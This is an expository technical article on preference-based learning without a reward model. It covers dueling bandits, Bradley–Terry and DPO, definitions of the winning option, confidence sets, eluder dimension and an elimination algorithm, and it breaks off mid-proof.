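# Learning from Pairwise Preferences Without a Reward Model

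## Comparisons, preference functions and the meaning of "best"

Preference-based learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from judgements of the form "this one rather than that one", without scores or measurements. In the simplest version, a learner shows a judge two options at a time from a list, finds out which one the judge prefers, and must work out which option on the list is best. The options can be anything a judge can compare, such as pages of search results, dishes, a chatbot's answers, or whole rules for choosing answers. Researchers usually call this version the *dueling bandits* problem, after the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines whose payouts a gambler can discover only by playing. Each option is called an "arm" and each comparison a "duel".

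Most systems that learn from pairwise comparisons assume that every option has a hidden numerical score, estimate the scores from the comparisons, and pick the option with the highest. A second family of methods instead estimates the probability that one option beats another. These methods keep every set of probabilities that the data have not yet ruled out, and eliminate an option once it loses to some other option under every remaining set. They don't need to assume that preferences come from hidden scores, an assumption that people's preferences can violate. But "best" becomes ambiguous, because there is no highest score to define it.

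The problem came out of web search. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, wanted a search engine to improve from its users' clicks. A click alone is poor evidence of quality because people tend to click on results near the top. But if the engine mixes the results of two ranking methods into one list, the clicks reveal which method the user favours. The paper named the problem but still assumed a hidden value behind every option. Yue, Broder and colleagues (2009; journal version 2012), in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, considered a finite list of options and put conditions on the probabilities themselves, chiefly that the options have a single order in which the higher one always beats the lower. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, dropped the ordering as well. They allowed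 any pattern of wins and losses, let the right choice depend on circumstances, and proposed a definition of the winner under which one always exists.

### The protocol

A learner has K options. In each round it picks two of them, i and j, and observes only which one won. This outcome is noisy because the same person may answer differently on another day, and different people may disagree. Each pair therefore has a probability, P(i,j), that i wins. Bengs, Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2021) survey the field in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*. In their basic case, these probabilities stay fixed and every round is independent of the others.

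Set out for all pairs, the probabilities form the *preference matrix*. One of the two options has to win, so

P(i,j) + P(j,i) = 1,

and an option compared with itself wins half the time. (If judges may declare a tie, half a win to each side restores this form.) That leaves K(K−1)/2 unknown numbers.

Option i beats option j when P(i,j) is above one half. How far above is the *gap*,

Δ(i,j) = P(i,j) − 1/2,

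and the gap determines how hard the pair is to settle. After n comparisons of the same pair the learner knows what fraction i has won. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent outcomes strays from its expected value, places the true probability within √(log(1/δ)/n) of that fraction, with a chance of error of at most δ. Once that interval no longer contains one half, the learner can declare a winner. As Yue and colleagues show, this takes a number of comparisons of the order of log(1/δ)/Δ². A gap of 0.05 therefore costs twenty-five times as many comparisons as a gap of 0.25, and no number of comparisons will settle an exact tie.

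Which option is better often depends on the context, x, such as the user and query for a search engine or the prompt for a language model. The *preference function* P(a,b | x) gives the probability that option a beats option b in context x. A *policy* is a rule that picks an option in each context, possibly at random. A language model is a policy whose contexts are prompts and whose options are answers.

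Policies can meet in comparisons too. Draw a context at random, let policies π and ρ each pick an option, and compare the picks:

P(π,ρ) = average over x of P(π(x), ρ(x) | x).

Dudík and colleagues use this step to treat each policy as an option in a much larger matrix, so definitions made for a list of options apply to policies unchanged. (They score a win as +1 and a loss as −1, so adding one to an entry and halving gives the probability of a win.) But a useful class of policies can be far too large for anyone to fill in the matrix cell by cell. The learner therefore has to assume that the preference function belongs to some known class of functions. The difficulty of learning then depends on how rich that class is, which theorists often measure by its eluder dimension, roughly the number of times a learner can meet a comparison whose result it can't predict from earlier observations.

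### What a reward model adds

A reward model gives each option one score, r. The usual bridge from scores to preferences is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, whose ancestry *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) traces to earlier work by Thurstone and Zermelo. It assumes that

P(i,j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two options have equal scores, each wins 50% of the time. An option that scores one point higher than the other wins 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher wins 88%.

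The Bradley–Terry model replaces K(K−1)/2 probabilities with K scores, so results on some pairs predict the results on others. Suppose option 1 beats option 2 with probability 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and option 2 beats option 3 with the same probability. Under the model the odds multiply, so option 1 must beat option 3 at odds of 2.25 to 1, or about 69% of the time. The learner can calculate this without comparing options 1 and 3.

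If option 3 instead beats option 1, also with probability 0.6, the three options form a cycle, like a noisy game of rock, paper, scissors. To reproduce these probabilities, the scores must satisfy r_1 − r_2 = r_2 − r_3 = r_3 − r_1 = ln 1.5, which is about 0.405. The three differences would then sum to about 1.216, but they always sum to 0 because each score is added once and subtracted once, so no scores can satisfy all three equations. Replacing the logistic curve with another would not help, as long as a higher score means a better than even chance of winning, because r_1 would have to exceed r_2, r_2 exceed r_3, and r_3 exceed r_1. Given equal numbers of comparisons on each pair, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model assigns all three options the same score and predicts a probability of 0.5 for every pair, even though one option in each pair wins with probability 0.6.

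A group's preferences can form a cycle even when each member's preferences are consistent. If three people rank three answers as 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, then two of them prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) uses a case of this kind, with pooled probabilities of 2/3 around the cycle, to show that a Bradley–Terry model can hold for every individual and fail for the group. A single person's preferences may also cycle when different attributes decide different comparisons, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out. How often real preferences cycle is an empirical question.

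### Two meanings of "no reward model"

The phrase "without a reward model" also has a weaker meaning in work on language models. The standard method there is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers ask people to choose between two answers to the same prompt and fit a reward model that makes those choices as likely as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. They then train the language model to earn high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the *reference model*, the version from which training started.

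Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to leave out the separate reward network. With a penalty of strength β on the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another), the policy π that best trades reward against penalty has a known form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Here y is an answer, π_ref is the reference model, and Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

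r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) takes a lot of computation, but it cancels because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both. The probability of a human choice then depends only on the language model and its reference model. Training adjusts the language model to make the recorded choices likely, without fitting a reward network or using reinforcement learning.

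Direct preference optimization still assigns each answer a single reward, β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], and assumes that preferences follow from differences between these rewards. The reward now comes from the language model itself, hence the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". The three-option cycle therefore leads to the same contradiction as it does for any other set of scores.

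A general preference function drops the assumption altogether. It takes both answers together and returns a probability, and the only constraint is that swapping the answers must turn p into 1 − p. The General Preference Model, which *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds on, does this by computing a score s(y,y′) for the pair, with s(y,y′) = −s(y′,y), and passing it through the logistic function. Because the score belongs to the pair, the model can represent a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. However, there is no longer a single quantity to maximise. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* describes the resulting procedure, which has two stages. The first fits a preference model by maximum likelihood, much as before, and the second looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither of two competing players gains by changing strategy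 alone.

Even a general preference function, if fitted to pooled judgements, describes only the pool as a whole. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a result that pairwise choices from a mixed group of annotators cannot identify the different types of annotator in it, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more answers.

### Four winners

Without scores, "best" must be defined using P alone. Four definitions are common, and they give different results on a matrix from the survey by Bengs and colleagues. Each entry is the probability that the row option beats the column option.

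| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Option 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Option 3 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option. Option 1 does so, narrowly, with 0.55 against each rival.

The *Copeland winner* is the option that beats the most other options, regardless of the margins. Option 1 beats two, option 2 beats one and option 3 beats none, so option 1 is also the Copeland winner.

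The *Borda winner* is the option with the highest average probability of beating the others. Option 1 averages 0.55, option 2 averages (0.45 + 1.00)/2 = 0.725, and option 3 averages 0.225. Option 2 is the Borda winner because it always beats option 3.

The *von Neumann winner* is a random mixture of options that wins at least half the time, on average, against every option. Here it puts all its weight on option 1, which wins with probability 0.50, 0.55 and 0.55 against options 1, 2 and 3. No other mixture qualifies, because options 2 and 3 each win only 45% of the time against option 1, so giving either of them any weight lowers the mixture's win rate against option 1 below one half.

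The three-option cycle has no Condorcet winner, since each option loses to one other. Each option also beats one other and averages 0.5, so the Copeland and Borda rules both produce a three-way tie. The mixture that gives each option a probability of one third wins (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.6)/3 = 0.5 of the time against any of them, so it is the von Neumann winner. Dudík and colleagues prove that a von Neumann winner always exists. They treat the matrix as a game in which two players each choose an option and the loser pays the winner. The game is symmetric, so neither player can have an advantage, and von Neumann's minimax theorem then guarantees a random strategy that does not lose on average against any opponent.

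If a Condorcet winner exists, it is also the only Copeland winner and the only von Neumann winner, but the Borda winner may differ. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) explains that the Borda and Condorcet winners always agree under the Bradley–Terry model, or under the weaker condition of *strong stochastic transitivity*. A learner that assumes the Bradley–Terry model therefore doesn't have to choose between these definitions. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that when i beats j and j beats k, the gap between i and k be at least as large as either of the other two. The matrix above violates this condition because the gap is only 0.05 between options 1 and 3 but 0.50 between options 2 and 3.

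The Borda winner always exists, apart from ties, and it takes account of large margins, which may carry information that a bare majority discards. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) reports that recent work has turned towards the Borda winner because it always exists. Its disadvantage is that it depends on which other options are on the list. If option 3, which loses to both of the others, is deleted from the matrix, option 1 becomes the Borda winner by 0.55 to 0.45. Copies have a similar effect. If the list contained nine identical copies of option 1, those copies would overtake option 2. Dudík and colleagues raise this objection to both the Borda and Copeland rules, because a class of policies may well contain many that behave identically.

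A Condorcet winner remains the Condorcet winner however many of its rivals are removed, while the Borda winner can change with each removal. The Condorcet winner, when one exists, is therefore the natural target for methods that work by eliminating options. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026) note in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* that most of the literature assumes a Condorcet winner exists or imposes a stronger condition.

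### Keeping regret low and naming the winner

There are two ways to charge a learner for its comparisons. *Regret* charges for showing inferior options. Let i* be the Condorcet winner, and let i_t and j_t be the options compared in round t. The usual definition of regret after T rounds is

R_T = sum over t = 1, …, T of [Δ(i*, i_t) + Δ(i*, j_t)] / 2.

(The two 2009 papers leave out the division by two.) In the matrix above, comparing options 2 and 3 gives a regret of 0.05, and comparing option 1 with either of them gives 0.025. Comparing option 1 with itself gives zero regret and no new information, so it amounts to a final commitment to option 1. A more lenient version, *weak regret*, counts only the better of the two options shown and is zero whenever one of them is the winner.

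When there is no Condorcet winner, i* in the formula is undefined. Dudík and colleagues replace it with the single policy that would have done best over the whole run against the options the learner chose. If regret against this policy grows more slowly than the number of rounds, no fixed policy has an average advantage over the learner's choices in the long run.

The alternative to measuring regret is to count every comparison equally. The learner must identify the Condorcet winner with probability at least 1 − δ. It may stop at any time and is judged by how many comparisons it uses. This suits paid annotators, whose time costs the same whichever answers they read. Regret is more appropriate for a live search engine, where users see each bad page of results.

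Distinguishing an option from a winner that beats it by a gap of Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² comparisons. Each comparison adds regret proportional to Δ, so the total regret is only on the order of 1/Δ. A near-tie therefore takes many comparisons to resolve but adds little regret while it remains unresolved. If the gap between two options is 0.001, a learner can keep showing both for years with hardly any regret and never find out which is better. Conversely, Yue and colleagues observe that older methods that efficiently find the largest item through noisy comparisons do poorly on regret, because they spend too much effort comparing items far from the top.

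A learner can also save comparisons by leaving the winner out of them. To establish that option 3 in the matrix is not the Condorcet winner, a learner could compare it with option 1, the actual winner, but the gap is only 0.05, so this takes on the order of 400 comparisons times the logarithmic factor. Comparing it with option 2, where the gap is 0.5, takes on the order of 4 times the same factor. Saad and colleagues built their algorithm around this kind of saving, and much of their analysis concerns how many comparisons it takes to find the useful opponent.

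A learner that can identify the winner quickly can still keep its regret low. It explores until it is confident of the winner, with δ set to 1/T, and then compares that option with itself for the remaining rounds. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in an earlier version of the survey, explain that this works because a wrong choice could add regret proportional to T but happens with probability at most 1/T, so on average it adds no more than a constant. Regret in any one round is at most one half, so a bound on the number of exploratory comparisons is also a bound on regret, up to that constant. However, the learner has to know T in advance.

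## Theory: estimating the preference function and its confidence set

The interval that Hoeffding's inequality puts around a pair's observed win rate is, in its basic form, valid only for a number of comparisons fixed in advance. A learner that looks at the results as they arrive, and lets them determine which pair to compare next, needs an interval that holds at every moment it might look. The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) constructs one as follows. Suppose each pair has its own list of outcomes, drawn beforehand, and the learner uncovers the next entry whenever it compares that pair. The learner's choices then affect only how far down each list it reads. With M pairs and T rounds there are at most MT places where an interval could fail, and dividing the error probability δ equally among them gives a half-width, after n comparisons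 of a pair, of

√(log(2MT/δ) / (2n)),

where log is the natural logarithm. For a single pair, with T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the half-width after 100 comparisons is 0.25, against 0.14 for an interval valid only at n = 100. Covering all 45 pairs among ten options raises it to just 0.29.

Watching many pairs at once therefore requires few extra comparisons per pair. But each pair needs its own comparisons, because results on one pair provide no information about another, and a list of 1,000 options has 499,500 pairs.

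### Fitting a class of preference functions

To learn about one pair of options from another, the learner starts with a class F of candidate preference functions. Each candidate f assigns a probability f(a,b) to every pair, with f(a,b) + f(b,a) = 1. The class might be three hand-written tables or every setting of a neural network's weights. The theory assumes *realizability*, meaning that the true function P is in F. *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) makes this assumption for an agent such as a robot. Its options are whole sequences of actions, and a human overseer picks the better of two, but the method works for any kind of option.

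Let o_t be 1 if the first option shown in round t won and 0 if it lost. The least-squares fit f̂ is the candidate that minimises

Σ (f(a_t,b_t) − o_t)².

It may seem odd to fit probabilities to a column of zeros and ones, since a prediction of 0.6 is never close to any single outcome. It works on average. If the true probability is P and a candidate predicts p, the expected squared error is

(p − P)² + P(1 − P).

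The second term is noise and is the same for every candidate, so the expected error is lowest at p = P. With one pair and no restriction on p, the fit is the observed win rate. The expected absolute error, by contrast, is P(1 − p) + (1 − P)p, which is a straight line in p and therefore lowest at 0 or 1. A learner that minimised it would predict that the option that usually wins always wins.

The main alternative is the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of a candidate's probability for the outcome that occurred. Minimising it is maximum likelihood estimation. A candidate's expected log loss exceeds that of the true function by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the candidate's, which is zero only when they agree.

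Log loss penalises errors near 0 and 1 much more heavily than errors of the same size near 1/2. Suppose an option wins 2% of the time and a candidate predicts 0.1%. Squared error penalises this mistake as much as predicting 51.9% for an even contest, while log loss penalises it about 57 times as much. The heavier penalty makes statistical sense because lopsided comparisons have little noise. Di, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, note that the variance of a comparison peaks at 1/4 when the options are evenly matched and falls towards 0 as the result becomes certain.

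Squared error is convenient for general function classes because it never exceeds 1, whereas log loss is infinite if a candidate function assigns probability zero to an outcome that occurs. Researchers who assume a Bradley–Terry reward model usually choose log loss. Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause explain in *Bandits with Preference Feedback* that earlier work fitted such preferences by regression, which required the reward and the resulting probability to belong to the same class of smooth functions. They say regression is valid but uses more comparisons than necessary, and their simulations support this.

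### Building the confidence set

The fit is only a best guess. To find the other functions that remain plausible, Chen and colleagues keep every candidate that is close to the fit on the comparisons made so far:

Σ (f(a_t,b_t) − f̂(a_t,b_t))² ≤ β, with β = 8 log(2TN/δ).

Here T is the number of rounds (the paper uses K, which here is the number of options), and δ is the probability that the true function ever falls outside the set. N is the *covering number*, the smallest number of functions such that every candidate lies within 1/T of one of them on every pair. For a finite class, N is at most the number of candidates. For an infinite class, candidates count as the same if they could hardly be told apart with, say, 10,000 comparisons. The learner refits and rebuilds the set in every round.

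The covering number can be enormous without doing much harm, because only its logarithm enters β. For functions that are linear in d known features, with the features and the weights both scaled to length at most 1, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* bounds the covering number at distance ε by (1 + 2/ε)^d. The proof compares volumes. If we pick as many weight vectors as possible that are more than ε apart, the balls of radius ε/2 around them don't overlap and all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + ε/2, so the number of vectors is at most the ratio of the large ball's volume to a small ball's. With d = 10, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, log N is about 99 and β is about 896. For three candidates β is 112, so moving to this infinite class multiplies it by eight.

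The true function stays in the set because noise can't make a wrong candidate look better than the truth for long. For a candidate f, let D_t be its error f(a_t,b_t) − P(a_t,b_t), and let e_t = o_t − P(a_t,b_t) be the noise. Expanding the squares gives

(squared error of f) − (squared error of P) = Σ D_t² − 2 Σ D_t e_t.

The first sum grows whenever f is wrong, while the second has an average of zero. A standard inequality for sums of noise shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for all N candidates in a finite class and in every round:

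2 Σ D_t e_t ≤ ½ Σ D_t² + 4σ² log(N/δ).

The constant σ, the size of the noise, is at most 1/2 for outcomes of 0 and 1. When f is the fit, its squared error is at most that of P, because P is also in the class, so Σ D_t² ≤ 2 Σ D_t e_t. Combining the two inequalities gives Σ D_t² ≤ 8σ² log(N/δ). This sum is the squared distance between the fit and the true function P, so P satisfies the condition for being in the confidence set. For an infinite class, the same argument applies to the N representatives, with a small added term for the distance between each function and its representative.

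Chen and colleagues' β corresponds to σ = 1, which makes β four times larger than binary outcomes require. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013), an early source for this kind of confidence set, keeps σ² in the formula. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) does too, with a radius of 8σ² log(2|F|T) for a finite class F.

The learner cannot tell from the confidence set that realizability has failed, because the set always contains the fit and so is never empty. For example, the best Bradley–Terry fit to the three-option cycle is 0.5 on every pair. With more comparisons, the set shrinks around 0.5, and a learner using this model becomes more confident that all three pairs are tied, when none of them are.

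### A worked example

If the class contains three candidates, T = 10,000, and δ = 0.05, then β = 8 log(2 × 10,000 × 3/0.05), or about 112.

| Candidate | Option 1 beats option 2 | Option 1 beats option 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.30 |

Suppose A is true and the fit settles on it. Each comparison of options 1 and 2 adds 0.3² = 0.09 to B's distance from the fit, so B leaves the set after 1,245 comparisons. C's distance grows by only 0.0025 each time, so C would stay in the set for all 10,000 rounds. This does no harm for this pair, because option 1 wins under both A and C. But A and C differ on options 1 and 3. Each comparison of that pair adds 0.16 to C's distance, so C leaves the set after another 681 comparisons.

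A simple interval for the first pair needs far fewer than 1,245 comparisons. If option 1 has won 60% of the time, the interval excludes 0.30 once its half-width drops below 0.3, which takes 72 comparisons. Most of the difference comes from loose constants. With σ = 1/2 and the sharper radius 8σ² log(N/δ), the least-squares set excludes B after 91 comparisons.

With so few candidates, log loss does even better. When A gives the true probabilities, the ratio of B's probability for an outcome to A's averages exactly 1. The running product of these ratios therefore behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game, and the chance that it ever reaches N/δ is at most δ/N. The learner can safely drop any candidate whose total log loss exceeds the lowest total by more than log(N/δ), which is 4.1 here. B's total grows faster than A's by an average of 0.19 per comparison.

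| Rule | Comparisons needed to reject 0.30 when option 1 wins 60% |
|---|---|
| Least-squares set, β = 8 log(2TN/δ) | 1,245 |
| Least-squares set, β = 8σ² log(N/δ), σ = 1/2 | 91 |
| Simple interval for the pair | 72 |
| Log-loss set for three candidates | about 22 |

The interval must allow for any probability from 0 to 1, while the log-loss set only has to separate three known values. But the main reason to use a function class is that a candidate's errors on different pairs all count towards the same limit, so a learner can reject the candidate's prediction for a pair without ever comparing that pair.

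### Width and the eluder dimension

The *width* of a pair is the largest difference between the probabilities that any two functions in the confidence set give it. In the example, the width for options 1 and 2 starts at 0.30 and falls to 0.05 when B leaves the set. A small width means that the learner can already estimate the pair's preference probability accurately. For a pair the learner has compared n times, the width is at most 2√(β/n), since every function in the set is within √(β/n) of the fit. With a useful function class, the width also shrinks on pairs the learner has rarely or never compared.

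How fast that happens depends on more than the covering number. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* shows this with a bandit example that is easy to adapt to comparisons. Suppose one unknown option out of K beats every other option with certainty, and all the others tie with each other. There are only K candidate functions, so log N is small. But comparing two of the tied options rules out only those two, so in the worst case the learner needs about K/2 comparisons to find the winner.

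The *eluder dimension*, which Chen and colleagues take from Russo and Van Roy, captures the missing quantity. At a scale ε, it is the length of the longest sequence in which every comparison could still be a surprise, meaning that there are two functions in the class that

- have squared differences summing to at most ε² over all earlier comparisons in the sequence, and
- differ by more than ε on the new comparison.

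(The full definition takes the longest sequence at any scale of ε or above.)

For linear functions the dimension is roughly the number of features. Once the learner has made comparisons in d independent directions, it can predict the rest by combining them. The proof tracks how much the learner has explored each direction. Let ψ be the vector of features of a pair, with length at most L, and let the weights have length at most S. Define the matrix V = λI + Σ ψψᵀ, where the sum runs over earlier comparisons and λ = ε²/(4S²). If two weight vectors differ by v, agree to within ε² on the past and disagree by more than ε on the new pair, then vᵀVv ≤ 2ε² while (vᵀψ)² > ε². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives ψᵀV⁻¹ψ > 1/2. Adding the new comparison multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + ψᵀV⁻¹ψ, so each surprise increases it by more than half. But after m comparisons the determinant is at most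 (λ + mL²/d)^d. Therefore

1.5^m ≤ (1 + 4mL²S²/(dε²))^d,

and m can be no larger than the order of d log(LS/ε). With ten features, L = S = 1 and ε = 0.1, at most 224 surprises are possible, whether there are fifty options or fifty million.

The dimension limits how often the learner can meet a wide pair. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) shows that, with one comparison per round, the width can exceed ε in at most (4β/ε² + 1)d rounds, where d now denotes the eluder dimension. If the current pair depends on a group of earlier comparisons, any two functions that differ by more than ε on the pair must also differ by more than ε² in total squared distance over the group. Two functions in the set can differ by at most 4β in total squared distance over all past comparisons, so a wide pair must depend on fewer than 4β/ε² separate groups. By the definition of the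 dimension, a sequence of wide pairs longer than the bound would include one that depends on too many groups.

Sorting the widths from largest to smallest and adding them up gives the bound that Chen and colleagues use:

sum of widths over T rounds ≤ 1/T + d + 4√(βdT).

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total width over T rounds grows like √T, so the average width shrinks like 1/√T. If the learner uses a suitable rule to choose comparisons, its regret in each round is at most a constant times the width in that round, so its total regret also grows no faster than √T.

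### What it costs to drop the scores

An unstructured preference matrix for K options has an eluder dimension of K(K − 1)/2, equal to its number of unknowns. Each pair can be a surprise once, because its probability can differ even when all the others agree, but not again, because the first comparison would already have used up the allowance of ε². A vector of scores has only K − 1 unknowns, since adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. For 100 options, the matrix has 4,950 unknowns and the score vector has 99.

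The comparison is less one-sided when options have features. If d features describe each option, a linear reward model has d weights. A simple general alternative uses products of one option's features with the other's, arranged so that swapping the options reverses the sign. It has d(d − 1)/2 weights, or 45 when d = 10, however many options there are. Such a model can represent cycles, sometimes with a single unknown weight. For example, suppose one feature of each pair is +1 for (1,2), (2,3) and (3,1), and −1 when their order is reversed. The function 0.5 + 0.1 × (feature) then reproduces the cycle in which each option beats the next with probability 0.6.

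The general bounds are very loose for short lists, though. For ten options, about 176,000 comparisons spread evenly over the 45 pairs narrow every pairwise interval to a total width of 0.1. The bound on the sum of widths, applied to the full matrix, does not guarantee an average width of 0.1 until about 500 million comparisons. Pairwise intervals are therefore the better choice for a short list. For a neural network, the eluder dimension may be too large for the bound to be useful. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, even a single ReLU neuron, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, has an eluder dimension that grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

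### The flat ends of the logistic curve

Scores reduce the number of unknowns but create another difficulty, because the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model is nearly flat at both ends. Its slope is 1/4 in the middle. If scores range from −5 to 5, differences reach 10, where the slope is about 1/22,000. Theorists write κ for the inverse of the smallest slope. It grows roughly as e^(2S) when scores range from −S to S.

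On the flat parts, large differences in scores barely change how often an option wins. Suppose a learner compares options 1 and 2 only with a very poor option 3. If option 1 is 6 points better than option 3, it wins 99.75% of the time, and if option 2 is 8 points better, it wins 99.97% of the time. Yet option 2 would beat option 1 in 88% of direct comparisons. Lopsided comparisons quickly show which option is better, but it takes many more of them to measure by how much. Telling a difference of 6 from a difference of 8 takes around 150 times as many comparisons as telling 0 from 2.

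For linear scores passed through a curve, Chen and colleagues bound the eluder dimension by a multiple of dr² times a logarithm, where r is the ratio of the curve's steepest slope to its shallowest. With scores from −5 to 5, r² is about 30 million. Many papers, including that of Di and colleagues, assume a lower limit on the slope and treat it as a constant. Pásztor and colleagues include κ in the radius of their confidence intervals.

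A better proof can't remove the exponential factor from a regret bound whose main term contains the ordinary eluder dimension. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) proves that, for models of this kind, this dimension can be bounded only if the slope is bounded away from zero. *Eluder dimension* (2026), by Bakhtiari and colleagues, shows that for the logistic curve with log loss, the dimension of the whole class grows exponentially with the range of scores.

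Two papers from September 2026 avoid this problem for learners that assume rewards. Both use the fact that a successful learner ends up comparing good options with one another. Those options have similar scores, so the comparisons fall on the steep part of the curve.

Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, fit a reward function r̂ by log loss and keep every reward function whose loss is close to the minimum. Let ω(a,b) be the largest disagreement within this set about the difference in reward between a and b. Their algorithm, GINOP, shows the pair that maximises

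r̂(a) + r̂(b) + ω(a,b).

The first two terms favour good options, and the third favours pairs whose difference is still uncertain. Since ω(a,a) = 0, the third term also discourages the learner from comparing an option with itself too early. The paper proves that each round's regret, measured in reward, is at most ω for the pair shown.

To add up these disagreements, Ben Yahmed and colleagues define a new eluder dimension that weights the squared error in scores by the slope of the curve at the true difference. An error on the flat part of the curve then counts as a surprise only if it is large enough to change the probability noticeably. For linear rewards, regret is of order d√T + κd³, up to logarithmic factors, whereas several earlier methods had bounds of κd√T. The main term matches a known lower bound, and they conclude that learning from preferences can be as statistically efficient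 as observing rewards directly.

That conclusion holds only for very long runs. With ten features and scores from −5 to 5, the "lower-order" term κd³ is about 22 million. If we ignore constants and logarithms other than the slope of 1/4, the √T term does not exceed it until about a trillion rounds. The paper's simulations used 30 options and 2,000 rounds, averaged over 20 runs, with linear, smooth nonlinear and neural-network methods. GINOP had lower regret than every competitor, except that MR-LPF did about as well on the smooth nonlinear problem. These results are encouraging, but the theorem cannot explain them, because 2,000 rounds is far too few for the √T term to dominate.

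Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, choose the two options differently. The first option, a, has the highest reward under the fitted function r̂. The learner then chooses the opponent b together with a reward function r from the confidence set, so as to maximise

2r(b) − r̂(b) − 2r(a).

This favours an opponent that scores well under r̂ and whose difference from a is uncertain. With these coefficients, the regret in the round is at most the error of r̂ in estimating the difference between a and b, plus twice the error of r in estimating that difference. If both errors are at most u, the regret is at most 3u. Regret here is the sum of both options' shortfalls, so their true scores also differ by at most 3u, and the comparison lies on the steep part of the curve. The number of rounds with larger errors may be exponential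 in the range of scores but grows only logarithmically with T.

For linear rewards between −B and B, the resulting bound is of order d√(BT) plus a term that depends on T only through logarithms. This extra term contains the square of the inverse slope, so for large score ranges it is far larger than the corresponding term for GINOP. Zhang and colleagues also stress that both options must be good, because if the first is excellent and its opponent is terrible, the comparison is back on the flat part of the curve.

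Neither algorithm is easy to run with a large general class. GINOP has efficient versions for some simpler classes, but Ben Yahmed and colleagues leave the general case open. Zhang and colleagues prove their guarantees assuming that the learner exactly solves a joint optimisation over options and reward functions in every round.

### What carries over to general preferences

The confidence sets carry over directly because the least-squares version does not use scores, and the log-loss version for a finite class uses only the probability that each candidate assigns to each outcome. The definitions of covering number, width and eluder dimension apply to any class of preference functions.

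A class that models the preference probabilities directly, without a logistic function, has no flat ends. For a full preference matrix, the eluder dimension is K(K − 1)/2 no matter how lopsided the preferences are. The General Preference Model does have flat ends, because it also uses the logistic function.

The method for handling the flat ends does not extend to general preference functions. Both September papers choose options by their estimated rewards, which a general preference function does not provide, and Ben Yahmed and colleagues leave models other than Bradley–Terry to future work. Both papers also assume that small regret implies a close comparison, which fails without scores. In the matrix from the survey by Bengs and colleagues, comparing options 2 and 3 adds a regret of only 0.05, yet option 2 beats option 3 every time. Strong stochastic transitivity would restore the implication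 but rule out cycles. Under it, the gap between two options is no larger than the gap between the Condorcet winner and the weaker of the two.

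## Theory: removing beaten options from a finite list

If a Condorcet winner exists, one reliable loss to any rival rules an option out. On a finite list, this gives a simple method that needs no reward model or class of preference functions. The learner keeps a confidence interval for each pair, removes an option once an interval shows that it loses to some rival, and stops when one option is left. The hard part is keeping the number of comparisons low, because the learner doesn't know in advance which rivals beat which options.

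### An elimination algorithm

Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, give a short algorithm of this kind, called RR-DB. All K options start in the candidate set. In each round t the algorithm

1. compares the pair of candidates that it has compared least often so far,
2. computes, for every pair of candidates i and j, an upper bound on P(i,j), which is the share of comparisons that i has won against j plus √(log(Kt/δ)/n), where n is the number of times it has compared the pair, and
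3. removes option i if its upper bound against any candidate j is below 1/2.

The first step keeps the counts for all surviving pairs within one of each other. In the third step, the rival that eliminates an option need not be the winner or even a good option.

To prove that the winner survives, suppose again that each pair has its own list of outcomes, drawn beforehand. When the learner has compared a pair n times, the round number t is at least n, so the half-width is at least √(log(Kn/δ)/n). By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed share is further than this from the true probability with a chance of at most

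2 exp(−2 log(Kn/δ)) = 2δ²/(K²n²).

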